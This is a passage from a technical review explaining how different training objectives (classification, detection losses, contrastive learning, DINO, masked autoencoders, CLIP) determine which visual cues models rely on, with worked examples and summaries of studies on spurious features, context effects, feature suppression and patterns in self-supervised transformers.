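Puli and colleagues then tried losses that fall as an example's score rises to a threshold and increase again beyond it, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. A model that relies on the shortcut has large margins where the shortcut is right and small ones where it is wrong, so these losses penalize it. They reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and text tasks, without any annotation of the shortcut in the training data. The labels were the same, so the shape of the loss can itself change which cue a model uses.

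Training choices other than the objective also affect which evidence a model uses. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, made models less likely to use background and texture. The effect extended to a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The evidence for photographs comes from attribution maps, so it is weaker than evidence from an intervention would be. Still, it is a reason not to attribute every difference between two published models to their objectives.

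### Spurious features in ImageNet classifiers

Researchers have conducted two large surveys of unwanted cues across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) started with a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to images, because such a model's features are easier to visualise. For each category, they selected the five features that contributed most to the class score. Five online workers then looked at images that strongly activated each feature and judged whether the feature belonged to the labelled object, a separate object or the background.

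The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 category-feature pairs to be spurious. These affected 357 categories, and in 15 categories all five features were spurious. One feature, which seemed to respond to mountains, was spurious for Alpine ibex, marmots and skis but a proper part of the categories "valley" and "volcano". A classifier needs such a feature for some categories, and nothing in cross-entropy stops it from giving the feature a large weight for the others.

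These counts show which features affect one classifier's scores, but a feature can raise a score without deciding the label. *Spurious Features Everywhere* uses a stricter criterion, counting a feature only if it triggers the label when the labeled object is absent. Its method finds the components along which a category's training images differ most in their contributions to the class score. A researcher inspected ten components per category, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the findings. They agreed on 322 harmful features in 233 categories. The total is lower partly because the criterion is stricter, but the two surveys also used different models and examined different numbers of features.

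Classifiers can rely on cues that appear in only a minority of a label's training images. A bird feeder was visible in about 15% of the training images for "hummingbird", yet classifiers gave that label to photographs of feeders alone. Graffiti alone was also enough to produce the label "freight car", and plants alone were enough for "koala". Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains but more often with fireboats, and classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat". As in the two-cue example, the shared cue determined the label when the cues conflicted.

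To compare classifiers, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the labeled object. They then computed how often a real photograph of the category got a higher probability for the label than a photograph with only the spurious feature. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 is chance. Among the models trained only on the 1,000 categories, scores ranged from 0.63 for an adversarially trained network to 0.88 for one of the most accurate. The researchers kept only photographs that had already misled at least two of four chosen classifiers, so the scores can rank models but don't show how often spurious features cause errors in ordinary use.

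The list of categories also made a difference. One vision transformer scored 0.850 when trained on the 1,000 categories and 0.917 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000. The larger list adds separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Training on a photograph labeled "bird feeder" lowers the weight the model gives to feeders as evidence for "hummingbird". But the larger version also has many more images, which may account for some of the gain.

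Changing the training images can reduce the problem without new categories. Singla and colleagues added noise to training images outside the object and penalized classifiers for sensitivity to those outside regions. Accuracy on images with noisy surroundings rose by 12 percentage points, with no loss on clean images. This method needs a map of the object's own features for each training image, which ordinary labels don't provide.

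More recent classifiers still show this kind of reliance. *UNBOX* (2026), a method for describing in words what a classifier responds to, found that one classifier relied more on scenery typical of outdoor sports than on anything specific to baseball when identifying a "baseball player". As a result, it confused the category with soccer.

Many classifiers have a final step that makes a large background especially useful. They divide the image into a grid of cells, average the cells' representations and then compute the class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that with a linear readout this equals scoring every cell separately and averaging the scores:

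z = (1/N) Σ_i z_i

where *N* is the number of cells and z_i is the vector of class scores for cell *i*. On a 7 by 7 grid, suppose a fish covers six cells that each score 8 for "fish", and water covers the other 43 cells, which each score 1. The fish contributes 48/49 to the final score and the water 43/49. Weak evidence spread across the background counts for almost as much as strong evidence from a small object.

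Karjauv computed such grids for five ImageNet classifiers. In about 94% of the photographs, at least one cell on the object gave the correct category the highest score. When he hid the box around the object, at least one background cell still did so in 25 to 38% of photographs, depending on the model. With the object visible, at least one background cell did so in about 90% of photographs for the two models that use attention, which mixes information from across the image. Most of these two models' background responses therefore came from the object itself, so we can't tell from a cell's position alone which part of the image supplied the evidence.

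### What the detection loss adds

A detector examines many candidate regions in each image. During training, each region gets the name of an annotated object if it overlaps that object's box enough, and otherwise the label "background". Song, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting the Sibling Head in Object Detector*, write the loss for one region as a class term plus a box term. Over all regions, this becomes:

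L = Σ_i L_class(p_i, y_i) + Σ_(i with an object) L_box(t_i, t*_i)

Here p_i contains the predicted probabilities for region *i* and y_i is its correct label, while t_i and t*_i are the predicted and correct positions of the box. The class term is usually cross-entropy. A common box term, the smooth L1 loss, is d²/2 for an error *d* smaller than 1 and |d| − 1/2 for a larger one. (In practice, detectors often weight the terms differently and add a further loss for the step that proposes the regions.)

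Extending the two-cue example shows what this loss changes. Suppose each photograph contains one animal, either a fish or a bird, in exactly one of ten candidate regions. Fish and birds are equally common, and the scene (water or no water) indicates the right animal 95% of the time. Without any evidence, a detector minimizes its average class loss by giving every region a probability of 0.90 for "background" and 0.05 for each animal, which results in a loss of 0.39 per region. If the only evidence is that the scene is water, the best probabilities are 0.90 for "background", 0.095 for "fish" and 0.005 for "bird", and the average loss falls to 0.34.

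All ten regions still have the same probabilities because they share the same scene. About 94% of the remaining loss comes from not knowing which region contains the animal, and only evidence that differs between regions can reduce that part. A detector therefore could not do well on this collection from the water alone, although a classifier could.

The boxes force the detector to use local evidence to find the animal, but not to name it. If the animal's outline indicates the right name 90% of the time and the scene does 95% of the time, the weights are again 2.20 and 2.94. The detector then gives the label "fish" a probability of 0.32 for a fish away from water, the same as the classifier did.

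Some context varies across regions of an image. An angler's hands are right beside the fish, so they help show both where it is and what it is. The detection loss can therefore reward a model for relying on hands, although it gives the model less reason to rely on a lake that fills the photograph.

Measurements on real detections fit this division. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) tested how well context alone could separate correct detections from an equal number of false ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For three categories, accuracy from context was at most 75%, 67% and 58% when the false detections had confused the object with another category, but only 57%, 55% and 54% when the error was a badly placed box.

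An object's surroundings also contain a lot of information about its label. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) compares classifiers trained on the object alone, the object with its context, or the context alone. The context-only classifiers scored high, though lower than the others, and did worse when the context extended to the whole scene. The most useful context was therefore near the object, and this nearby context can also differ between regions of an image.

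### Class and box branches

Many detectors predict an object's label and bounding box from the same features, with a separate final output for each. Several studies found that the two tasks do better with different features.

*Rethinking Classification and Localization for Object Detection* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared two designs for a detector's final layers, which it calls heads. A fully connected head has separate weights for each position inside a region, while a convolutional head applies the same filters at every position. The researchers trained the detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with annotated objects in 80 categories. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that depends on both the predicted labels and how closely the boxes fit the objects.

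A detector that used a single fully connected head to both name objects and predict their boxes reached 36.8 AP. Using a fully connected head for names and a convolutional head for boxes raised the score to 38.8, while swapping the two heads lowered it to 32.6. To see why, Wu and colleagues placed about 14,000 test boxes around each object, with overlaps ranging from none to complete. The fully connected head's class scores followed the amount of overlap more closely, so it was better at distinguishing a whole object from a part of one. The convolutional head was better at correcting the edges of boxes that already overlapped the object reasonably well.

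These results concern the design of the heads and do not identify the cues. Song and colleagues come closer to identifying them. Their heat maps show that features from distinctive areas of an object were informative for naming it, while features from around its boundary were informative for predicting its box. The researchers then built a detector that could take the features for the two tasks from different positions. The original detector scored 36.1 AP. Giving each task its own head raised this to 37.3, and letting the heads use different positions raised it to 38.2. The last step added only about 3 million weights to a model with 56 million, so greater size is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

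The tasks still depend on much of the same processing. When Song and colleagues separated them at earlier layers, AP fell to between 20 and 22. *Disentangle Your Dense Object Detector* (2021) also lets each branch choose its own positions, but in a detector that predicts at every point of a grid. Its class branch concentrates on distinctive parts, such as a person's face or a car's wheel.

A detector could label a tench mainly from its head and scales, but place the box using the tip of the tail and the line of the belly. Covering the tail might then leave the label correct but make the box too short. Average precision (AP) would count this as an error if the box overlapped too little with the true box, even though the evidence for "tench" was still visible. A test of which cues a detector uses should therefore record changes in the label and the box separately.

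### Objects in unusual places

A detector's design determines whether information from outside a region can affect that region's class score. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) sorts detectors into three groups. The earliest detectors cut each region out of the image before processing it, so they have no access to context. Two-stage detectors process the whole image and then cut regions out of the resulting features, which already contain some information from nearby. Single-stage detectors don't cut out regions. In experiments with controlled images and COCO photographs, both two-stage and single-stage detectors used context.

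Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested detectors by cutting an object out of one COCO photograph and pasting it into another. In their best-known example, they moved an elephant around a living room. The detector missed it in many positions and called it a chair in one. With the elephant present, the detector also missed a cup and some books elsewhere in the room and relabeled a chair as a couch.

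A repeat of the test used 29 images and moved the pasted object in steps of five pixels. A position counted as affected if the original objects' boxes and names no longer matched the earlier detections well enough. At a moderate matching threshold of 0.5, 20.6% of positions were affected. Many of these changes occurred because the new object covered part of an old one. Counting only cases in which it covered none of the original detections lowered the figure to 4.5%.

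That remainder is too large to ignore, but Rosenfeld and colleagues mention two possible causes other than learned associations between objects. Pasting creates sharp edges that ordinary photographs lack. Detectors also discard a box when it overlaps a higher-scoring one, so a change to one detection can bring back or remove a neighbouring one.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers separated the effects of pixels inside and outside a detection box. A detector had labeled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box didn't change the label. When the researchers also blacked out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the detector labeled it correctly. Putting random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". In this one image, the background inside the box had caused the original error, and pixels outside the box could still affect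 the result.

Nemes and Jordan (2018) found weaker effects in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*. They used masked COCO photographs to measure how much two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, relied on the presence of other kinds of object, and usually found no strong dependence. Where they did find one, it was similar in both detectors, which suggests that it came from the photographs rather than from either detector's design.

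The two results are compatible because removing a usual companion is a milder test than pasting an elephant into a living room. A detector may hardly need the companion when the object itself is clear, but it may still have learned to associate the two, as *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) suggests. That study generated images that would produce a chosen detection, and the images also contained objects that commonly accompany the target, although these had not been requested.

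### Objects without their usual neighbours

Newer benchmarks measure how unusual a combination is, so that researchers can compare many objects on one scale. In Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, the measure is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / (−log p(a, b))

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain category *a*, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. If fish and boats each appear in 10% of photographs and appear together in 5%, the NPMI is ln(5) / ln(20), or 0.54. The NPMI is 0 for pairs that appear together as often as chance predicts, and negative for pairs that appear together less often. *ContextShift* (2026) uses the same measure for objects and backgrounds, and reports that changing the context of training images helps detectors recognise objects independently of their surroundings.

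For each COCO category, Gairola and colleagues compared photographs containing the objects that most typically appear with it to photographs containing the least typical ones. Co-DINO, a modern detector, scored 9.5 AP lower on the atypical photographs with a ResNet-50 encoder and 5.4 AP lower with a larger transformer encoder.

Real photographs of objects with unusual companions may also be harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden objects. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 realistic scenes with known combinations of objects, and discarded scenes in which unwanted objects appeared. They tested the ResNet-50 version of Co-DINO alongside a classifier that names every category in an image. The classifier started from DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels, and was then trained on COCO, like the detector. The classifier's score, F1, combines the share of its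 answers that are correct with the share of objects it finds.

When the target object was alone, the setting made little difference to either model. When four typical objects accompanied it, the detector scored 85.5 and the classifier 88.6. With four atypical objects, the detector scored 77.3, but the classifier fell to 48.0. The number of objects was not the main problem, since the classifier scored well with four typical ones.

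The objects are unlikely to have been hard to recognise in the generated images. In a study with an earlier version of the scenes, people identified 98.3% of the target objects when they were alone and 97.3% when they were with objects that never accompany them in COCO. The classifier identified 98% and 67%, respectively.

The detector's smaller drop matches the prediction from the extended example, since a detector needs local evidence to place a box. On real photographs, however, the gap between typical and atypical companions was larger for the detector, at 9.2 AP, than for the classifier, at 5.5 points of F1. One possible reason is that the generated scenes were meant to show every object in full, which gives a detector clear local evidence. In ordinary photographs, objects are often small or partly hidden, so context helps more.

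Neither result isolates the effect of the training objective. The two models had different encoders and different training before COCO, and AP and F1 measure different things. Gairola and colleagues compare scores only within one family of models. No published experiment appears to have trained a classifier and a detector from the same starting weights on the same photographs, then applied the same test of context to both.

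Their experiments do show that changing the training images can remove most of the difference between the classifier and the detector, even when both losses stay the same. Copying objects from some COCO photographs and pasting them into others during training reduced the classifier's average gap on the generated scenes from 22.2 points to 4.3, and the detector's from 6.3 to 3.9.

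## Self-supervised models: learning from images without labels

In self-supervised learning, the prediction task comes from the images instead of from labels or boxes. The three main versions train an encoder to match two crops of the same photograph, to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, or to fill in hidden parts of an image. Training favours a cue only if it helps with the task.

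### Contrastive learning on two crops

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, an influential form of contrastive learning. SimCLR randomly crops and blurs photographs and changes their colours. The encoder turns each crop into a representation *h*, and a small network called the projection head turns *h* into another list of numbers, *z*. After training, researchers discard the projection head and fit a linear probe to *h*.

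The loss for crop *i*, whose partner is crop *j*, is:

loss = −log [ exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(s_ik / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between z_i and z_j, which runs from −1 to 1, and the sum covers all the other crops in the batch. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. This loss, called InfoNCE, is cross-entropy again, except that the correct answer is the partner crop instead of a category. Suppose there are three candidates, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, the other two have 0.5 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5. The partner then gets a probability of 0.61, and the loss is 0.50.

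A larger example shows which cues can lower this loss. With 4,096 candidates and no evidence, each candidate gets a probability of 1/4,096, and the loss is ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) A cue helps by ruling out candidates:

| What the cue does | Candidates left | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4,096 | 8.3 nats |
| sorts images into 10 equal groups | about 410 | 6.0 nats |
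| sorts images into 1,000 equal groups | about 4 | 1.4 nats |
| differs for every image | 1 | 0 |

ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so an encoder that recognised only the category would be in the third row. A classifier with 1,000 equally common categories starts with a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and can reduce it to zero by identifying the category. Telling one photograph of a tench from another doesn't lower that loss. A contrastive model that recognises only the category can still lower its loss by 1.4 nats, using details such as the colour of the angler's jacket or the shape of the shoreline. If those details are enough to identify the photograph, also recognising the fish doesn't lower the loss any further.

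The table describes an ideal guesser, but in SimCLR the temperature limits how low the loss can go, because similarities cannot exceed 1. If the partner has a similarity of 1 and the other 4,095 candidates have 0, the loss is still 6.3 at temperature 0.5, but only 0.17 at 0.1.

### Colour statistics and augmentation

Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues show that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell photographs apart, and suggest that networks use this shortcut when cropping is the only alteration. This is plausible because sixteen levels each of average red, green and blue give 4,096 combinations (16 × 16 × 16), as many as there are candidates in the example. Real photographs don't spread evenly over these combinations, but a full histogram contains much more detail than three averages.

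Random colour changes make the shortcut less useful. When the researchers strengthened these changes from an eighth of the standard level to the full level, a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same increase lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. The alterations therefore help define the task in contrastive learning, and we can't tell from the loss alone which cues can lower it.

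An encoder can also get better at matching crops while its representation gets worse for classification. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues varied the temperature and whether the loss used cosine similarity. One version matched crops correctly 92.1% of the time, but its linear probe reached only 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Another matched them correctly 87.8% of the time, and its probe reached 64.4%.

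Random cropping also favours some cues. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, another two-crop method, rely on the people in photographs of fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to cropping, since features of a person near the centre are enough to match the crops.

The encoder can retain a cue that the alterations destroy. In another experiment, the SimCLR researchers added random rotations during training, then trained small networks to recover the angle from either *h* or *z*. The networks were right 67.6% of the time from *h* but only 25.6% from *z*, where guessing would give 25%. The loss acts directly on *z*, so training removed nearly all information about rotation there but left much of it in *h*, one step earlier. A linear probe on *h* can therefore use cues that contribute nothing to the training task.

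### Feature suppression

Once one cue identifies the partner, other cues can hardly lower the loss further, and the encoder may never learn them. This effect is called feature suppression. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define it strictly in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its representations is the same for every value of that feature. If an encoder suppressed species in this sense, its representations of tench and salmon would have the same distribution, and no probe could separate them better than chance.

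Robinson and colleagues prove that, for any given feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether it suppresses the feature or distinguishes all its values. Their proof assumes independent, evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of wrong candidates. More training or a better optimiser therefore can't be relied on to prevent suppression.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured suppression by placing two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. After training encoders with SimCLR or with labels, they fitted linear probes to see how well each encoder represented the small digit. These are the probes' accuracies, with SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2:

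| Width of the other digit | SimCLR | Trained with labels | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

When the other digit was three times as wide, the SimCLR encoder represented the small digit only slightly better than an untrained network did, while accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 helped, but accuracy on the small digit still fell to 39.9% at the largest size. In a separate test with eight digits of equal size, SimCLR's probes still reached about 99%, so the number of objects didn't cause the drop. The large digit suppressed the small one because it was an easier way to match the crops. An angler usually takes up more of a photograph than the fish does,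 so the angler could suppress the fish in the same way.

In a second experiment, Chen, Luo and Li attached a random number to each image as extra colour channels. The alterations didn't change these channels, so both versions of an image had the same number. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a random number of fewer than 15 bits was enough to make the encoder ignore the photographs' actual colour channels entirely. A 12-bit number has 4,096 possible values, as many as there are candidates in the earlier example. Using larger batches does little to prevent this, because each extra bit doubles the number of images needed. The researchers estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

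A random number in a colour channel is an artificial cue, and Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their test images are not fully realistic. But a watermark or a camera's colour cast could also survive the usual alterations and help a model match crops.

Robinson and colleagues investigated which features encoders represent poorly, using Hermann and Lampinen's artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained 33 encoders with different settings and found that those with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse. Encoders trained at high temperatures represented colour well and the other two features poorly, while those trained at low temperatures showed the opposite pattern.

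The three-candidate example helps explain why. Each wrong candidate affects the training step in proportion to its probability. The more similar of the two wrong candidates has 69% of their combined probability at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the candidates that are hardest to tell from the partner. If an encoder mainly uses colour, those are images with similar colours, so it needs shape or texture to separate them. But Robinson and colleagues also prove, under the same idealised assumptions, that if all the candidates share a feature, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature.

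A small change to the loss was enough to reduce suppression. Training computes the loss twice, once normally and once after lowering the partner's similarity by a fixed amount and raising all the others by the same amount. This weakens whatever the encoder currently uses to find the partner. On the artificial images, the change improved the readout of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were modest. On photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, a contrastive model's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, a linear readout explained 0.62 of the variation in one measure of breathing, up from 0.57.

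### Self-distillation

DINO, a method from 2021, also trains on crops of the same photograph, but it doesn't directly push different photographs apart. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each copy turns a crop into probabilities over a long list of outputs, none of which has a meaning fixed in advance. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

loss = −Σ_k t_k log s_k

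Here t_k is the teacher's probability for output *k* and s_k is the student's probability for the same output on a different crop. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two outputs and the student assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.55. It falls to 0.33 when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. Training on this loss directly updates only the student, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights.

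The two networks would also agree if they gave the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one dimension from dominating, and by sharpening the teacher's probabilities, which stops them from becoming uniform.

Some of the student's crops are small, while the teacher's crops always cover a large part of the image. Training therefore favours information that is available both in a detail and in the wider scene. Unlike InfoNCE, DINO's loss doesn't require a different output for each photograph, so the calculation in nats doesn't apply directly. DINO could lower its loss by giving the same output to all photographs of anglers holding fish. But the groupings "fish", "person holding something" and "riverbank" could all remain stable across crops, and the loss doesn't determine which one the network learns.

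Dropping the comparison with other photographs doesn't necessarily prevent suppression either. Chen, Luo and Li found suppression in BYOL, an earlier self-distillation method, in preliminary tests that used random numbers as extra colour channels.

DINO's loss applies only to the class token, which summarises the whole image. A later method, iBOT, added a loss for individual patches, which DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use. Training hides some patches from the student, which must predict the teacher's features for them from the visible parts of the image. All three newer models combine this patch prediction with DINO's matching of crops.

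### Reconstructing hidden patches

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns only by filling in what is missing. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, it hides a large fraction of an image's patches at random and learns to reconstruct them from the rest. The encoder processes the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. The loss is the average squared error over the set *M* of hidden patches:

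loss = (1 / |M|) Σ_(i in M) ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²

Here x_i contains the true pixel values of patch *i*, and x̂_i contains the predicted ones. Researchers discard the decoder after training.

Suppose a photograph is divided into 196 patches, of which 20 show the fish, 50 the angler and 126 the water. With random masking, about 10% of the terms in the loss are for fish patches and 64% are for water patches. Each term's effect on training also depends on how hard the patch is to predict. Calm water is easy to fill in from neighbouring patches, while a hidden eye or fin is harder.

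An easy cue can't replace the others in this task, because the colour of the angler's jacket doesn't reveal what a hidden fin looks like. Suppression should therefore be weaker than in contrastive learning. There is some indirect evidence for this. In tests on handwritten digits, Chen, Luo and Li found that random numbers in extra channels had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which also learns by reconstructing its input. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes earlier work that reduced suppression by adding a reconstruction loss to contrastive learning, but argues that this takes too much computation at the scale of CLIP. Robinson and colleagues mention evidence that combining the two losses protects some features but harms others.

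A model trained to reconstruct images keeps many cues because the task requires them, but the task doesn't specifically reward telling a tench from a salmon. The model may encode information about species in a form that is hard for a simple readout to extract.

### Global and local cues

Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, compared vision transformers of the same size under six kinds of training. They included a classifier, CLIP, DINO, a contrastive model called MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT, which also learns by predicting hidden patches. To classify an image without training a readout, they found the 20 training images with the most similar representations and used those images' labels. They also tested whether patch representations could match a point on one object, such as the tip of a beak, to the same point on another object of that kind. The scores below come from each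 model's best layer:

| Model | Source of the training target | ImageNet accuracy | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | labels | 83.8% | 28.6% |
| CLIP | captions | 75.8% | 30.7% |
| DINO | another crop | 76.1% | 28.3% |
| MoCo v3 | another crop | 71.6% | 25.9% |
| MAE | hidden patches | 45.2% | 22.7% |
| BEiT | hidden patches | 26.8% | 24.1% |

The models differ by 57 percentage points in classification but only 8 in point matching. Learning from hidden patches thus produces representations that are poor for classifying whole images but fairly competitive for identifying parts of objects. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the classifier had an advantage on ImageNet from training on the same categories, and CLIP was trained on different images.

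Walmer and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much information each token takes from every other token. In their last layers, the classifier, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 had only long-range attention, while MAE and BEiT still had a mixture of short-range and long-range attention. The late attention of DINO and MoCo v3 concentrated on the main object, while that of the classifier and CLIP formed sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning. Yet the classifier was the most accurate of the six models, so attention on the object is a poor measure of how well a model recognises it.

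In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) mainly compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, a method that reconstructs hidden patches, using the same architecture and ImageNet photographs for both. They added random noise at different spatial frequencies to test images and measured how far the accuracy of linear probes fell. High-frequency noise, which disrupts fine detail such as scales but leaves broad outlines visible, reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's. Tests on images with altered textures also indicated that SimMIM relied more on texture and MoCo v3 more on shape.

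The attention maps were consistent with this. In MoCo v3's later layers, a patch on the object and a patch elsewhere had almost the same map, which traced the object's outline. In SimMIM, each patch took information mostly from nearby or similar patches. DINO's attention resembled MoCo v3's, while MAE's and BEiT's resembled SimMIM's.

These differences are consistent with the losses, since matching crops depends on a summary of the whole image, while filling in a patch depends on what surrounds it. But the alterations to the images may account for some of the difference. Contrastive training usually includes random blurring, which removes fine texture from some crops and so makes texture less reliable for matching them. The experiment compared two complete training methods and didn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the alterations.

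The comparison also depends on how the encoder is tested. MoCo v3 did better with a linear probe, but SimMIM did better after fine-tuning, which updates the whole encoder using labels. SimMIM's encoder therefore contained useful information that a linear probe couldn't extract. Its last few layers also behaved partly like a decoder, and probes did better on earlier layers. Likewise, in Walmer and colleagues' study, BEiT's best layer for classification was the eighth of twelve. Testing only the last layer of such a model can underestimate what the encoder represents.

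Park and colleagues also trained models on a weighted sum of the two losses. With a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss and 0.8 on reconstruction, the early layers used fine detail, as in SimMIM, and the late layers used broad shapes, as in MoCo v3. Models trained on both losses outperformed SimMIM and MoCo v3 with linear probes and after fine-tuning.

### Patterns on white noise

Training newer models to fill in hidden patches has the side effect of making them represent spatial structure that isn't in the image. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, gave self-supervised transformers images of white noise, in which each pixel is independent of its neighbours, so the patch representations should have no spatial structure. But DINOv2 formed strong, regular grids across the image, and DINOv3 formed strong, smooth waves. The original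 DINO had only a faint gradient from top to bottom. The title refers to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds and other random shapes, though the models' patterns don't look like objects.

To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues used eight noise images and recorded the keys, the numbers that attention uses to compare patches, in the last layer. They subtracted the average over patches from each response and computed an index:

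κ = ⟨A, B⟩ / E

*A* is the average response to four of the images, *B* is the average response to the other four, and *E* is the average squared size of a single response. The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. Anything specific to one noise image largely cancels out, so κ is the share of the response that stays the same across noise images. If half of each response's energy came from a fixed pattern and half from the particular noise, κ would be about 0.5.

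The researchers measured 24 models from 11 families. The four trained only with a loss on the whole image, including DINO and MoCo v3, had values from 0.08 to 0.24. The 20 trained with a loss on patches had values from 0.48 to 0.96. Among these 20, MAE had a value of 0.67, the standard DINOv2 models 0.65 to 0.78, and the DINOv3 models 0.95 or 0.96.

Published models differ in many ways, so Lin and colleagues also trained two small transformers with the same images, order, alterations, schedule and random seed. One used DINO's image-level loss, and the other added iBOT's patch-level loss. Within ten passes through the data, the second model had a strong recurring pattern in its last layer. The pattern stayed much weaker in the first model throughout training. In the reverse experiment, they continued training a published iBOT model with and without its patch-level loss, and removing that loss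 greatly weakened the pattern. The training objective therefore caused the difference in these experiments. Schaffer and colleagues could not establish the same for the inverted patch maps of CLIP models.

Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches teaches a model strong expectations about what a patch should contain, and that noise exposes these expectations because it provides no evidence against them. The controlled training shows that the patch-level loss sustains the pattern, but it doesn't test this explanation. Models without a patch-level loss also have strong patterns in their middle layers, but these fade towards the final layers.

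The pattern also affects ordinary photographs. In the medium-sized DINOv3 model, the 2% of directions in the representation that carry the pattern account for 65% of the variation between patches. This hurts methods that find objects by grouping similar patches without a trained readout. On one photo collection, such a method drew a box that matched an object in 68.7% of images with DINO, but only 42.5% with DINOv3. Scaling down the pattern's directions raised DINOv3's score to 68.1%, and adding the pattern to DINO's representations lowered DINO's score to about DINOv3's original level.

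A linear probe on the same DINOv3 model had an accuracy of 77.2% on ImageNet both with and without the correction. The model therefore still represents the objects, and a readout trained on labels can find them. For the tench, a map of similar patches might group part of the fish with part of the river because of the model's own pattern, even if a probe trained on the same encoder recognises the fish correctly.

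## Models trained to match images with captions

Caption writers choose their own words, so training on captions has no fixed list of categories. The name of a lake can help the model match a caption to its photograph as much as the species of a fish can.

### Two encoders and a symmetric loss

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder produce lists of numbers of the same length. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment*, set out how training uses them. The similarity of an image with representation *f* and a text with representation *g* is the cosine of the angle between the two:

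S = (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

For a batch of image-caption pairs, let S_bc be the similarity of image *b* and caption *c*. Each pair *b* contributes two losses:

image to text: −log [ exp(S_bb / τ) / Σ_c exp(S_bc / τ) ]

text to image: −log [ exp(S_bb / τ) / Σ_c exp(S_cb / τ) ]

The first loss is low if the image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second is low if the caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. Both have the same form as SimCLR's InfoNCE loss, with a caption in place of the second crop. CLIP averages them over the batch and learns the temperature τ along with the weights.

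Suppose a batch has two pairs and τ is 0.1. The first image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to the other, so its own caption gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. In the other direction, the first caption has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.25 to the second, so its own image gets a probability of 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The pair's loss is the average, 0.39.

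Suppose a slightly larger batch has four captions: "Dad with a tench at Willow Lake", "Dad with a carp at Willow Lake", "A tench on crushed ice" and "Sunset over Willow Lake". For the image that belongs to the first caption, an ideal guesser with no evidence has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. Recognising either the tench or the man leaves two possible captions and lowers the loss to 0.69. The two cues are therefore equally useful here, and together they identify the caption.

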